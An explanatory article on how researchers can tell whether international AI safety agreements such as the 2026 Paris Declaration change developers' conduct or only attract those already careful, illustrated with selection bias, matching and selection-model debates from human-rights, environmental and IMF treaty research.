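# Do international AI agreements make AI development safer, or do they only attract those who were already careful? How the effect can be estimated

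## What does it mean for an AI agreement to cause safer development?

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine governments and the heads of nine AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. This joint statement covers how to test and control frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. It is one of a growing number of international AI agreements, a term that covers any commitment on AI that states or developers choose to join, from a treaty to a signed declaration.

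Because joining is voluntary, members may behave more safely than outsiders for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A company that already tests its models carefully gives up little by promising to do so. To find out whether such agreements make AI development safer, researchers have to work out what members would have done without them, which nobody can observe directly. Economists, political scientists and medical researchers have developed several methods for estimating this, mostly while studying other subjects.

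### The Paris Declaration

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which is short and mostly concerns future work. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, particularly for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over an AI system. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué on the meeting gave no timetable and no sanctions.

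The governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The United States is absent even though its Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to the French account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

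Accounts differ on who joined the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) summarises a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office that named six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. That list omitted Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and added the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may account for some of the difference. The discrepancy is a problem for anyone comparing joiners with non-joiners, because the groups are so small that moving one company from one to the other can change the result.

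### What safer conduct would prove

Suppose that by the end of 2027 the nine companies that signed have opened more of their models to outside evaluators than Google, Meta and xAI have. That alone would prove very little about the agreement's effect. The signatories might have opened more models because they signed, but they might also have already been moving toward doing so, or a new domestic law might have pushed them to.

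Many of the signatories appear to have been willing beforehand. On 17 June 2026, at a working lunch in France between AI executives and the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" to set accepted standards for testing, according to the Associated Press report in KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Almost five months later, he signed a declaration promising something close to it. At least seven of the nine companies on the Dutch list had their chief executive or head at the lunch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended, but their companies did not sign. Being invited to the lunch therefore does not explain which companies signed, and whatever does explain it could also explain how carefully each company behaves.

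Developers agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this commitment without changing anything it was already doing.

A joiner's *counterfactual* is what it would have done if it had not joined, or if the agreement had not existed. The effect of joining on a company is the difference between what it did and its counterfactual. If a company opens eight models to outside evaluators in the year after signing and would have opened seven anyway, the effect is one model, even if a rival opened only two.

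The average of these differences over everyone who joined is the *effect on joiners* (statisticians call it the average treatment effect on the treated). If six of nine signatories would have done the same without the declaration, and the other three each opened three extra models because of it, the effect on joiners is nine extra models divided by nine companies, or one each. This average doesn't measure how joining would affect companies that stayed out. The effect on a reluctant developer, if someone persuaded it to join, could be much larger, since it has more to change. It could also be zero, if the developer signed and carried on as before. So an agreement with almost no effect on its current members may still be worth extending, or it may be useless, and we can't tell which from the effect on joiners.

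An agreement is *screening* when the actors who join are those already willing to comply. It is *constraining* when joiners act differently from how they would have acted without it. A *confounder* is anything that affects both whether an actor joins and how safely it behaves. One likely confounder is a chief executive's worry about losing control of AI systems, which can lead a company both to sign and to spend more on testing. Having banks and government ministries as customers might have the same two effects, even if nobody at the company is worried.

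Britain's record suggests that screening does not always sort the careful from the careless. In February 2025 about 60 signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on "open" and "ethical" AI at an earlier summit in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The prime minister's spokesperson said Britain signs only what it judges to be in its national interest, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Twenty-one months later, Britain is on the Dutch list and China is not. The texts and the politics around them differed, but it seems unlikely that Britain had become careful and China careless in the meantime. Governments also join for diplomatic and commercial reasons. When those reasons are unrelated to safety, they help researchers estimate an agreement's effect, because they keep some careful actors out and bring some careless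 ones in.

Joining can also be *signalling*, a way to inform others of the joiner's intentions. A signal carries information only if an actor with different intentions would find it hard to send, and a declaration with no timetable and no sanctions is easy to sign. Ratifying a treaty is harder. Even an easy signal may change what others do, for instance if a government puts less pressure on a company because it signed. That would be an effect of the agreement even though the company itself had changed nothing.

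One agreement can screen, constrain and signal at the same time. OpenAI may have signed because it already wanted common testing standards (screening), may now extend its shutdown mechanisms to internal systems it would not otherwise have covered (constraining), and may have reassured some governments by signing (signalling). It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the safer conduct comes from each effect than to ask which one the agreement has.

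### Four effects that share a name

People who ask whether an agreement "works" may have any of four comparisons in mind, and each has its own counterfactual.

1. What does signing do? The comparison is with the same actor, in a world where the agreement exists and that actor's name is not on it.
2. What does ratifying do? Here the comparison is with a state that signed and stopped there.
3. What does the agreement's existence do to everyone, including those who never joined? The comparison is with a world in which nobody wrote it.
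4. What does a stronger text do? The comparison is with a weaker text on the same subject.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation larger than the European Union and separate from it, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention is a legally binding treaty that states outside Europe can also join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ten parties signed it on 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, as ArtDependence's *Council of Europe opens first ever Global Treaty on AI for Signature* (2024) reported. Signing alone does not impose the treaty's obligations, which come with ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU's ratification on 15 May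 2026, twenty months after it signed, and gives no date yet for entry into force. Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025, and the database lists no ratification for either. The year in which researchers look for a change in the EU therefore depends on whether they count it as joining when it signed in 2024 or when it ratified in 2026.

The effect of an agreement's existence can differ from the effect of signing it. If the Paris signatories build a good set of shared tests and Google adopts them without signing, the declaration has made development safer. But a comparison of signatories with Google would show no gap, so a careless analyst would conclude that the declaration had failed.

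It is hard to compare the effects of stronger and weaker texts because the wording affects which states join. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi of how governments negotiated the convention, judges that exemptions for the private sector and national security will probably weaken the convention's effect. It also credits the compromises with making the convention accessible to more of the world. A stricter convention would have placed more demands on fewer states. A fair comparison would have to hold membership fixed, which real negotiations never do.

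### Routes from a signature to a laboratory

An agreement makes a model safer only if it leads somebody at a developer to run a test, delay a release or spend money that they would not otherwise have spent. It could do this in several ways.

The most familiar way an agreement can change AI development is through legal duty. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on obligations and meets them by passing or amending laws that bind developers. The EU already had much of that law in place. The declaration that accompanied its ratification, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, lists existing legislation, including the AI Act, as the means of carrying out the convention. This looks a lot like screening, since the EU could ratify easily because it had legislated first. The convention might still constrain the EU later if it discourages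 a future Commission from weakening the Act. Comparing conduct before and after May 2026 would not detect that effect, because the law would have been looser only in some later year.

Reputation gives a developer that has publicly promised to disclose risks a reason to do so, since it will look bad if outsiders can see that it hasn't. The shared repository planned in Paris would help with this, because evaluation results in one format are easier to compare. Reputation has little effect on what happens inside a company before release, where much of the danger the signatories had in mind lies.

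Agreements can also create pressure at home, where legislators, employees and courts can hold a government or company to its own words. The whistleblower channels that the Paris governments promised would give employees a way to do so. Domestic pressure can also come first and lead to the agreement. When President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China in November 2026, he was facing criticism over technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House cyber director, as NPR reported in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). If outages push a government both to sign agreements and to police developers harder, they are a confounder, and a study that doesn't account for them will attribute their effect to the agreement.

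Shared technical standards require less goodwill than any of this. Once a respected test exists, with software and instructions, running it takes less work than inventing one. The Paris signatories want to build on an existing network of national institutes for measuring advanced AI. Governments can use the same tests without having the same laws. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar point after the meeting, according to Libnanews, saying that states may take different approaches to monitoring models.

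An agreement can also make development safer by assuring developers that their rivals will hold back too. A developer may be willing to delay a model for three months of testing, but not if a competitor uses those months to overtake it. An agreement that binds both removes that risk, provided they can check on each other. The Paris Declaration gives its signatories little such assurance because it doesn't include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Between the United States and China, the obstacle is open reluctance. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead does not open up to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

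These routes differ in where and when their effects should appear. A legal duty should change conduct around the date when a law takes effect, and standards should spread to developers that never signed. If an agreement works through reputation, conduct that the public can see should improve more than conduct it can't. Assurance should have no effect until the important rivals have joined, after which the effect may be large.

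### The agreements in question

The first agreement covered here that anyone joined was a set of voluntary promises AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the promises to 21 May 2024, with further organisations added by February 2025. Developers promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

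Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), its declared aims are to promote cooperation and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", but these are not yet rules that a developer could follow or break.

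In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel was still not operational in mid-November (VOA, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state agency Xinhua described Xi's position more loosely, as working together so that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

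| Agreement | Date | Joiners | Legal force | Checking mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | AI developers | Voluntary | Developers report on themselves |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Open for signature 5 September 2024 | States and the EU; the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 | Binding on parties that ratify, once in force | A monitoring mechanism |
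| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | 29 countries, including China | Founding agreement of an intergovernmental body | None reported |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | United States, China | Political understanding | None reported |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Political commitment | Independent evaluation "where appropriate"; planned public repository |
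| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 November 2026 | United States, China | Political understanding, known from officials' accounts | None reported |

The convention has the most developed monitoring arrangements of the six agreements, and states outside the Council of Europe that become parties must help pay for them. The cost is small for a rich country, but it makes ratification a slightly better signal than a signature on a declaration.

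Several actors appear in more than one row. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed both the convention and the Paris Declaration. If British oversight of AI developers tightens in 2027, at least two agreements could have contributed, and there will probably be a domestic reason as well.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 does not belong in the table, although it is an international agreement about AI and came within days of the others. The United States signed it with nine partners, including Japan, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. According to VOA, they agreed to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that the industry needs. These commitments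 concern who gets chips and materials and whether they arrive. A signatory could keep all of them while its developers dropped every safety test. One would judge the pact's success by counting smuggled chips and interrupted shipments. The pact may well affect safety indirectly, by slowing a rival or making the rival hurry, but its members did not promise to develop AI more carefully, so their conduct cannot show whether such promises work.

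## Why does comparing members with non-members mislead?

The simplest way to judge an agreement is to measure how safely members and non-members behave and subtract one average from the other. The result combines the agreement's effect with any difference the two groups would have had without it. A few lines of algebra separate these two parts.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose researchers give every AI developer a yearly score on a safety scale from 0 to 100. Each developer has two possible scores for the year: Y₁ if it joins the agreement and Y₀ if it stays out. Researchers only ever see one of them, Y₁ for a joiner and Y₀ for a non-joiner. With E[ ] standing for the average over a group, the gap they observe is

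E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | stayed out]

The joiners' average counterfactual score, E[Y₀ | joined], does not appear in this expression. Subtracting it and then adding it back leaves the total unchanged, and lets us regroup the terms:

observed gap = (E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | joined]) + (E[Y₀ | joined] − E[Y₀ | stayed out])

The observed gap between joiners and outsiders equals the effect on joiners plus *selection bias*. The first bracket is the effect on joiners, which is the difference between what they did and what they would have done outside the agreement. The second is selection bias, which is the difference between what joiners would have done outside the agreement and what outsiders did. If the agreement doesn't change how outsiders behave, selection bias is the part of the gap that would exist even without the agreement.

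Suppose joiners score 70 on average and would have scored 62 without the agreement, while non-joiners score 40. The observed gap is 30 points, of which 8 are the agreement's effect (70 minus 62) and 22 are selection bias (62 minus 40). An analyst who credits the agreement with the whole gap overstates its effect almost fourfold.

Researchers can observe the 70 and the 40, but not the 62. The two observed numbers fit an effect of 30 with no bias just as well as an effect of zero with a bias of 30. They even fit an agreement that made its members 5 points worse, if the bias is 35. Adding more developers to the study makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but doesn't show how much of the gap is effect and how much is bias.

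Selection bias would be zero on average if a lottery decided which states joined. But states choose which treaties to ratify and what those treaties require. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on how treaties affect states, Simmons (2010) notes that almost every study in the field has serious trouble with selection.

### High compliance and easy promises

Counting how often members keep their promises avoids the comparison with outsiders, but it compares members' conduct with what the agreement requires, which may be a poor guide to what they would have done without it. If the agreement in the invented example had required a score of only 60, members who would have scored 62 anyway could have complied fully without changing anything.

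Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare. They disputed the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant, arguing that states may comply with many treaties because they write them to require little more than they would do anyway.

They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly avoid spending years negotiating treaties that they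 expect to break.

To account for a treaty's difficulty, Downs and colleagues defined its *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, depth is the required reduction relative to the pollution that would have occurred without the treaty. Because depth depends on this counterfactual, it is as hard to observe as the treaty's effect on the states that join. As rough substitutes for the counterfactual, they suggested the situation when states signed or a projection of the trend up to then. Depth also measures only what the treaty requires, and members may do more or less.

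Some arms control treaties are shallow, and it can be hard to know what would have happened without them. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, required large cuts in missile launchers and bombers. But it let the number of intercontinental missiles with several warheads each grow by 40 per cent, and it allowed bombers to carry cruise missiles. Downs and colleagues calculate that the total number of weapons could therefore grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had already planned, so a government could comply fully and still build most of what it wanted. The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40 per cent, which looks deep compared with the number at signing or the earlier trend. But the Soviet system that produced that trend then collapsed, so the trend is probably a bad guide to how many warheads there would have been without the treaty.

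Downs and colleagues also explained why weak enforcement and high compliance should occur together. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A country that breaks the treaty gains at first, then loses when the other raises its own tariff in retaliation. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty. States unwilling to punish each other can therefore keep only shallow treaties. If they know this, they will write shallow treaties, and compliance will be high.

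They were criticising what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members are the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. According to this school, states seldom break treaties on purpose. They usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to carry it out, or because economic and social conditions have changed. Its members recommend financial and technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes object to calls for enforcement because only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes sanctions look illegitimate, and because retaliation over a minor breach can start a cycle that does more harm than the breach did. They also argue that a state has less to gain from a violation it expects others to discover, even if no one would punish it.

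The managerial school's favourite example is a treaty that clearly required something costly. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success, and ships discharged between three and more than thirty times the legal amount. Governments then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which any port inspector could check. The tanks cost money and reduced the space for cargo, but almost all owners installed them. Downs and colleagues reply that this was enforcement too, because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are compatible with the treaty having had a large effect. The case is persuasive because owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks, which makes it unusually easy to guess what they would have done without the treaty.

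Most current AI agreements probably require little that their signatories wouldn't have done anyway. For example, the Paris promise on independent evaluation requires no change from a developer that already supports such evaluation. Even if every signatory keeps the promise, we learn almost nothing about whether the declaration works.

Comparing strict agreements with lenient ones also suffers from selection, because states choose the text. In *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) classified global environmental treaties since 1950 as hard or soft law. Hard law imposes clear obligations in precise terms and gives a third party some authority to apply them. They found that the larger the share of democracies among a treaty's members, the less likely it was to be hard law, even though earlier research had found that democracies join environmental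 treaties more readily than other states do. They suggest that democratic leaders avoid strict treaties because voters would punish them for a violation. If democracies also tend to have better environmental policies, the members of soft treaties will look good for reasons unrelated to the wording, and strict treaties will seem less effective than they are.

### Two pollution treaties

People often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a model of cooperation. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues considered its original version shallow, noting that most of the emission cuts came before ratification.

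They drew partly on work later published as Murdoch and Sandler (1997), *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. The ozone layer is a public good because it protects every country, including those that did nothing to save it. Economic theory predicts that countries acting alone will still contribute something to such a good, with each choosing the contribution that suits it best given what the others do. Economists call this Nash behaviour. Murdoch and Sandler tested whether the CFC reductions of the late 1980s fitted this pattern and concluded that they did. In a related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch reported that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the size of their emission cuts. On this reading, the governments that cut most were those that could afford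 to and wanted to, and the treaty recorded cuts they were already making.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, disputed the emissions data on which this finding depends. Murdoch and Sandler had found that reductions rose almost in a straight line with national income. Wagner showed that most of their figures were imputed, meaning estimated to fill in missing values, and that these figures overstated the reductions relative to what countries had reported to the United Nations Environment Programme. He also suspected that the imputation method itself had produced the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had the same data, and that a theory of their choices should use the information they had.

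That answer is somewhat convincing as an account of what governments believed, but less convincing as an account of how far emissions fell and why. Even with perfect data, showing that the cuts closely matched what countries would have done without coordinating would not rule out cooperation, because rich countries could also have cut the most under a negotiated agreement.

Reductions made before ratification may also be effects of the agreement, because a chemical company that expects a ban may close plants before the treaty takes effect. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions they would expect if countries cooperated with those they would expect if each acted alone, and reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler's. The Montreal evidence therefore supports only the claim that a large part of the early reductions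 may have been due to selection, and researchers disagree about how large.

In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, twenty-one countries agreed to cut their emissions of sulphur, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30 per cent by 1993. Every party met the target, though critics said the required cuts were too small to matter much for the environment. Several early evaluations concluded that emissions fell more than they would have without the protocol.

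Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that these evaluations had not accounted for states choosing whether to ratify. A government that is already replacing coal power stations to save money can promise a 30 per cent reduction at little extra cost, so it is more likely to ratify, and its emissions will fall whether or not it does. A government that depends on coal for another twenty years has reason to stay out. Emissions would then fall faster among ratifiers than among the rest, even if the protocol had no effect. Ringquist and Kostadinova added that this is also hard to sort out because there are few long series of data on environmental quality and many things other than policy affect it.

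### When the worst behaved join

In all these cases, selection bias makes an agreement look better than it is. It can also make an agreement look worse, because actors with poor records may join to deflect criticism. Heavy polluters have joined voluntary industry programmes, and governments that torture prisoners have ratified the Convention against Torture. In the *Wilson Quarterly*, Hathaway lists Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among its parties with documented records of severe abuse.

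In another invented example, joiners score 45 on the safety scale and would have scored 40 without the agreement, while non-joiners score 50. The agreement has improved its members' conduct by 5 points. But the selection bias is minus 10, so the observed gap is minus 5 and the agreement appears to do harm.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor, faced this problem in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which covers genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament in 166 countries over almost forty years. She first compared the years in which countries were party to a treaty with the years in which they weren't. For treaties open to all countries, the parties had better average ratings, though sometimes only slightly. On a five-point scale of torture where lower is better, parties to the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and non-parties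 2.76. For some regional treaties, the parties had worse ratings. Parties to the American torture convention averaged 3.26 and non-parties 2.96.

The averages also don't show which countries ratify. The Convention against Torture has an optional provision, Article 21, that lets other member states file complaints against a country that accepts it. The following table uses Hathaway's figures to show, at each level of torture, the share of at least moderately democratic countries that had ratified the convention and the share that had accepted Article 21.

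| Torture rating | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

Governments that tortured the most were as likely to ratify the convention as those that tortured the least, but almost none of the worst torturers accepted Article 21, which allows complaints about violations. Simmons helps explain this by distinguishing burdens that a government must bear before joining, which screen out the insincere, from consequences that it faces after a violation, which can constrain it. Complaints come after a violation, but governments can foresee them, so Article 21 also screens out those that expect to violate the treaty.

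As a result, the gap in the raw data is large. Countries that accepted Article 21 average 2.06 on the torture scale, and all other countries average 2.85. When Hathaway accounted for other characteristics of the countries, she found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Most of the 0.79 gap was therefore probably selection bias. The members of a strict agreement may behave well even if the agreement itself changed very little.

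Hathaway allowed for countries' circumstances by using regression, a statistical method that here estimates the rating expected for a country given those circumstances. They included democracy, income per person, war, population, the previous year's rating and anything else about the country that stayed constant. She then tested whether countries that had been party to a treaty for longer did better or worse than expected. For most of the treaties open to all countries, she found no significant difference. Parties to the Genocide Convention did significantly worse than expected, although their raw average was slightly better than that of non-parties. That result was no longer significant when she stopped allowing for constant national characteristics. Full democracies did better than expected under some treaties, but worse under the Convention against Torture.

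Hathaway offered several explanations for the poor results. Countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, which would be selection bias. Observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified, which would be a measurement error. Or ratifying may do harm, if a government that gets credit for its position comes under less pressure to change its conduct. She thought this last explanation most plausible where monitoring is weak and outside pressure to join is strong. She added that her findings do not prove that treaties make things worse.

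*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* argues that governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, and that this sometimes makes abuses worse. But it also finds that civil society groups have used the growing legitimacy of human rights to improve governments' conduct.

If those groups also hold non-members to a treaty's standards, studies like Hathaway's will miss part of the treaty's effect. Simmons makes this criticism of studies that measure the effect of ratification, including Hathaway's and her own later work. Countries that never ratify a treaty may still adopt its norms, just as Google might adopt the Paris signatories' tests. Suppose the outsiders in the first invented example would have scored 35 rather than 40 without the agreement. The agreement then raised their score by 5 points, and that rise makes the gap between members and non-members 5 points smaller. Hathaway allowed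 that treaties might improve human rights everywhere, or only over a longer period, and that her results might not show it.

Her method can also mislead when governments join a treaty to shield themselves from criticism. Regression can allow for income or war because there are data on them, but no dataset records why a government ratified. Of two countries with the same income, institutions and rating last year, one may ratify because it expects a wave of arrests and wants that protection. If its rating then worsens, the regression will show the change as an effect of the treaty. Similarly, an AI company could sign a declaration because it knows of a serious problem in a model it is about to release. Its size, revenue and past safety record would not reveal this motive, and the declaration would seem to have failed when the problem became public.

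## Can statistical adjustment separate the effect from prior cooperation?

If no dataset records why countries joined an agreement, researchers can look for measurable signs of their motives or infer the motives' influence from which countries joined unexpectedly. Political scientists tried both methods on the same data in a long dispute about a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which oversees the international payments system and lends to countries in financial trouble.

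### A promise about foreign currency

Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty requires governments to keep the current account free from restrictions. This means that when a bill comes due for imports or for interest on a foreign loan, the authorities should make foreign currency available to pay it. Governments that are short of foreign currency are tempted to refuse.

A country can belong to the IMF without accepting the Article VIII obligation, and transitional arrangements let it keep its old restrictions with no deadline. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting, and a country that accepts cannot formally withdraw. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, therefore used acceptance to test whether a legal promise changes what governments do.

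She argued that governments accept the obligation in order to reassure traders and investors, who doubt that an open policy will last. Accepting it makes the policy harder to reverse, because the obligation is clear, IMF staff regularly review the country's conduct, and outsiders have grounds to complain. She expected traders and investors to punish violations more than the IMF would.

The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent. Countries that had not signed restricted them in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent. The raw gap is 50 percentage points.

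Simmons used regression to allow for economic conditions, including growth, currency reserves, use of IMF credit and the time since a country last restricted payments. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) gives her largest estimate as 27 points, for countries in the second year after their last restriction. This estimate is right only if she measured everything that affects both signing and restricting.

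### Good behaviour before the signature

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. Starting about four years before signature, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Countries within four years of signing were 18 points less likely to restrict than other non-signatories in similar economic conditions, and they behaved much like countries that had already signed.

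The IMF's procedure probably explains much of this. Its staff first encourage a member to remove restrictions, and usually urge it to sign only once it has done so. But governments might also have removed restrictions early to prepare for the promise, as chemical companies may have closed plants in anticipation of the Montreal Protocol.

von Stein thought this less likely. Restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, which is odd if governments were protecting a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed also restricted less than those that never did, even when signature was more than four years away. Simmons and Hopkins replied that a government worried about breaking a promise would naturally make sure it could keep it first. If so, the original study had underestimated Article VIII by counting only what happened after signature.

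### Estimating a motive that nobody measured

von Stein suspected that some governments were simply more committed to liberal economic policies, or cared more about their standing with the IMF. No variable in the data recorded this. She therefore adapted a *selection model*, a method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s to correct for unmeasured differences between groups.

The model has an equation for signing and an equation for restricting payments. In simplified form:

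tendency to sign = measured characteristics + μ

tendency to restrict = measured characteristics + effect of signing + ε

Here μ and ε stand for the unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting, respectively. If governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, those most inclined to sign would have restricted less anyway. In an ordinary regression, that difference would appear as an effect of Article VIII.

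Researchers can't observe μ, but they can estimate it from how unlikely a country was to sign. If μ follows a bell curve, a country that signed despite its measured characteristics giving it only a 10 per cent chance must have had a strong unmeasured reason, on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. For a country with a 90 per cent chance, the average is only about 0.2. If the unlikely signatories also restrict less than their characteristics predict, researchers infer that μ and ε are negatively correlated and reduce the estimated effect of signing.

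von Stein used separate restriction equations for signatories and non-signatories, since restricting breaks a promise only for the former. Among signatories she found a correlation of −0.53. Among non-signatories it was −0.34, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. She suggested that the IMF was better at keeping unwilling countries out than at persuading every willing country to sign.

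After this correction, signing made countries 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in their first year without restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. von Stein attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the uncorrected effect to selection. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, because qualifying took enough effort to deter governments that did not intend to comply.

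This result depends on the assumed bell curve, which determines how strong an unmeasured reason for signing the researcher assigns to each surprising signatory. The correction also needs at least one variable that affects signing but doesn't otherwise affect restrictions. Without one, the correction relies entirely on the assumed curve. Simmons and Hopkins objected that von Stein gave no theoretical reason to think any of her variables met this condition.

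They also found a technical fault in von Stein's signing equation. She wanted it to use only the years up to signature, so she added a variable that equals one in every later year. Only signatories can have a one, so a one perfectly predicts that a country has signed. In 1,232 observations, the predicted chance of signing was above 99.9999 per cent. Such an equation has no best-fitting solution, so the software's estimates are unreliable however much data there is.

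Simmons and Hopkins then checked whether the correction for unmeasured motives had caused the estimate to fall. They reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, which removes only that correction. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it. Most of the fall from 27 points therefore came from other differences between the two studies, especially how they handled the time since the last restriction. This seems the most damaging objection, since it applies even if von Stein's assumptions are correct.

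Their rerun also made von Stein's remaining effect look less certain. She had reported an effect distinguishable from zero, but in the rerun the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, included zero, running from −3.5 to 28.5 points.

### Finding a twin for each signatory

Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, which compares each joiner with an outsider that looked similar beforehand. They proceeded in five steps.

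1. They divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a country signed Article VIII in the fifth year. Another 1,634 periods without a signature could serve as comparisons.
2. They estimated each country's *propensity score*, which is its chance of signing given its measured characteristics. It averaged 0.43 for signatories and 0.02 for the possible comparisons, most of which were therefore too different to be useful.
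3. They paired each signatory with a non-signatory that had restricted payments equally often over the first four years and had a similar propensity score. They dropped signatories without a close match, which left between 42 and 47, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.
4. They checked that the two groups were alike. None of 19 important characteristics differed significantly between them.
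5. They compared restrictions in the fifth and sixth years, using regression to adjust for small remaining differences.

They measured political will indirectly, through other policies. A government determined to open its economy would probably also let capital move freely and join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They included both, along with a measure of democracy.

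They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the year after. The second figure is close to Simmons's original estimate, but its confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be very small or very large.

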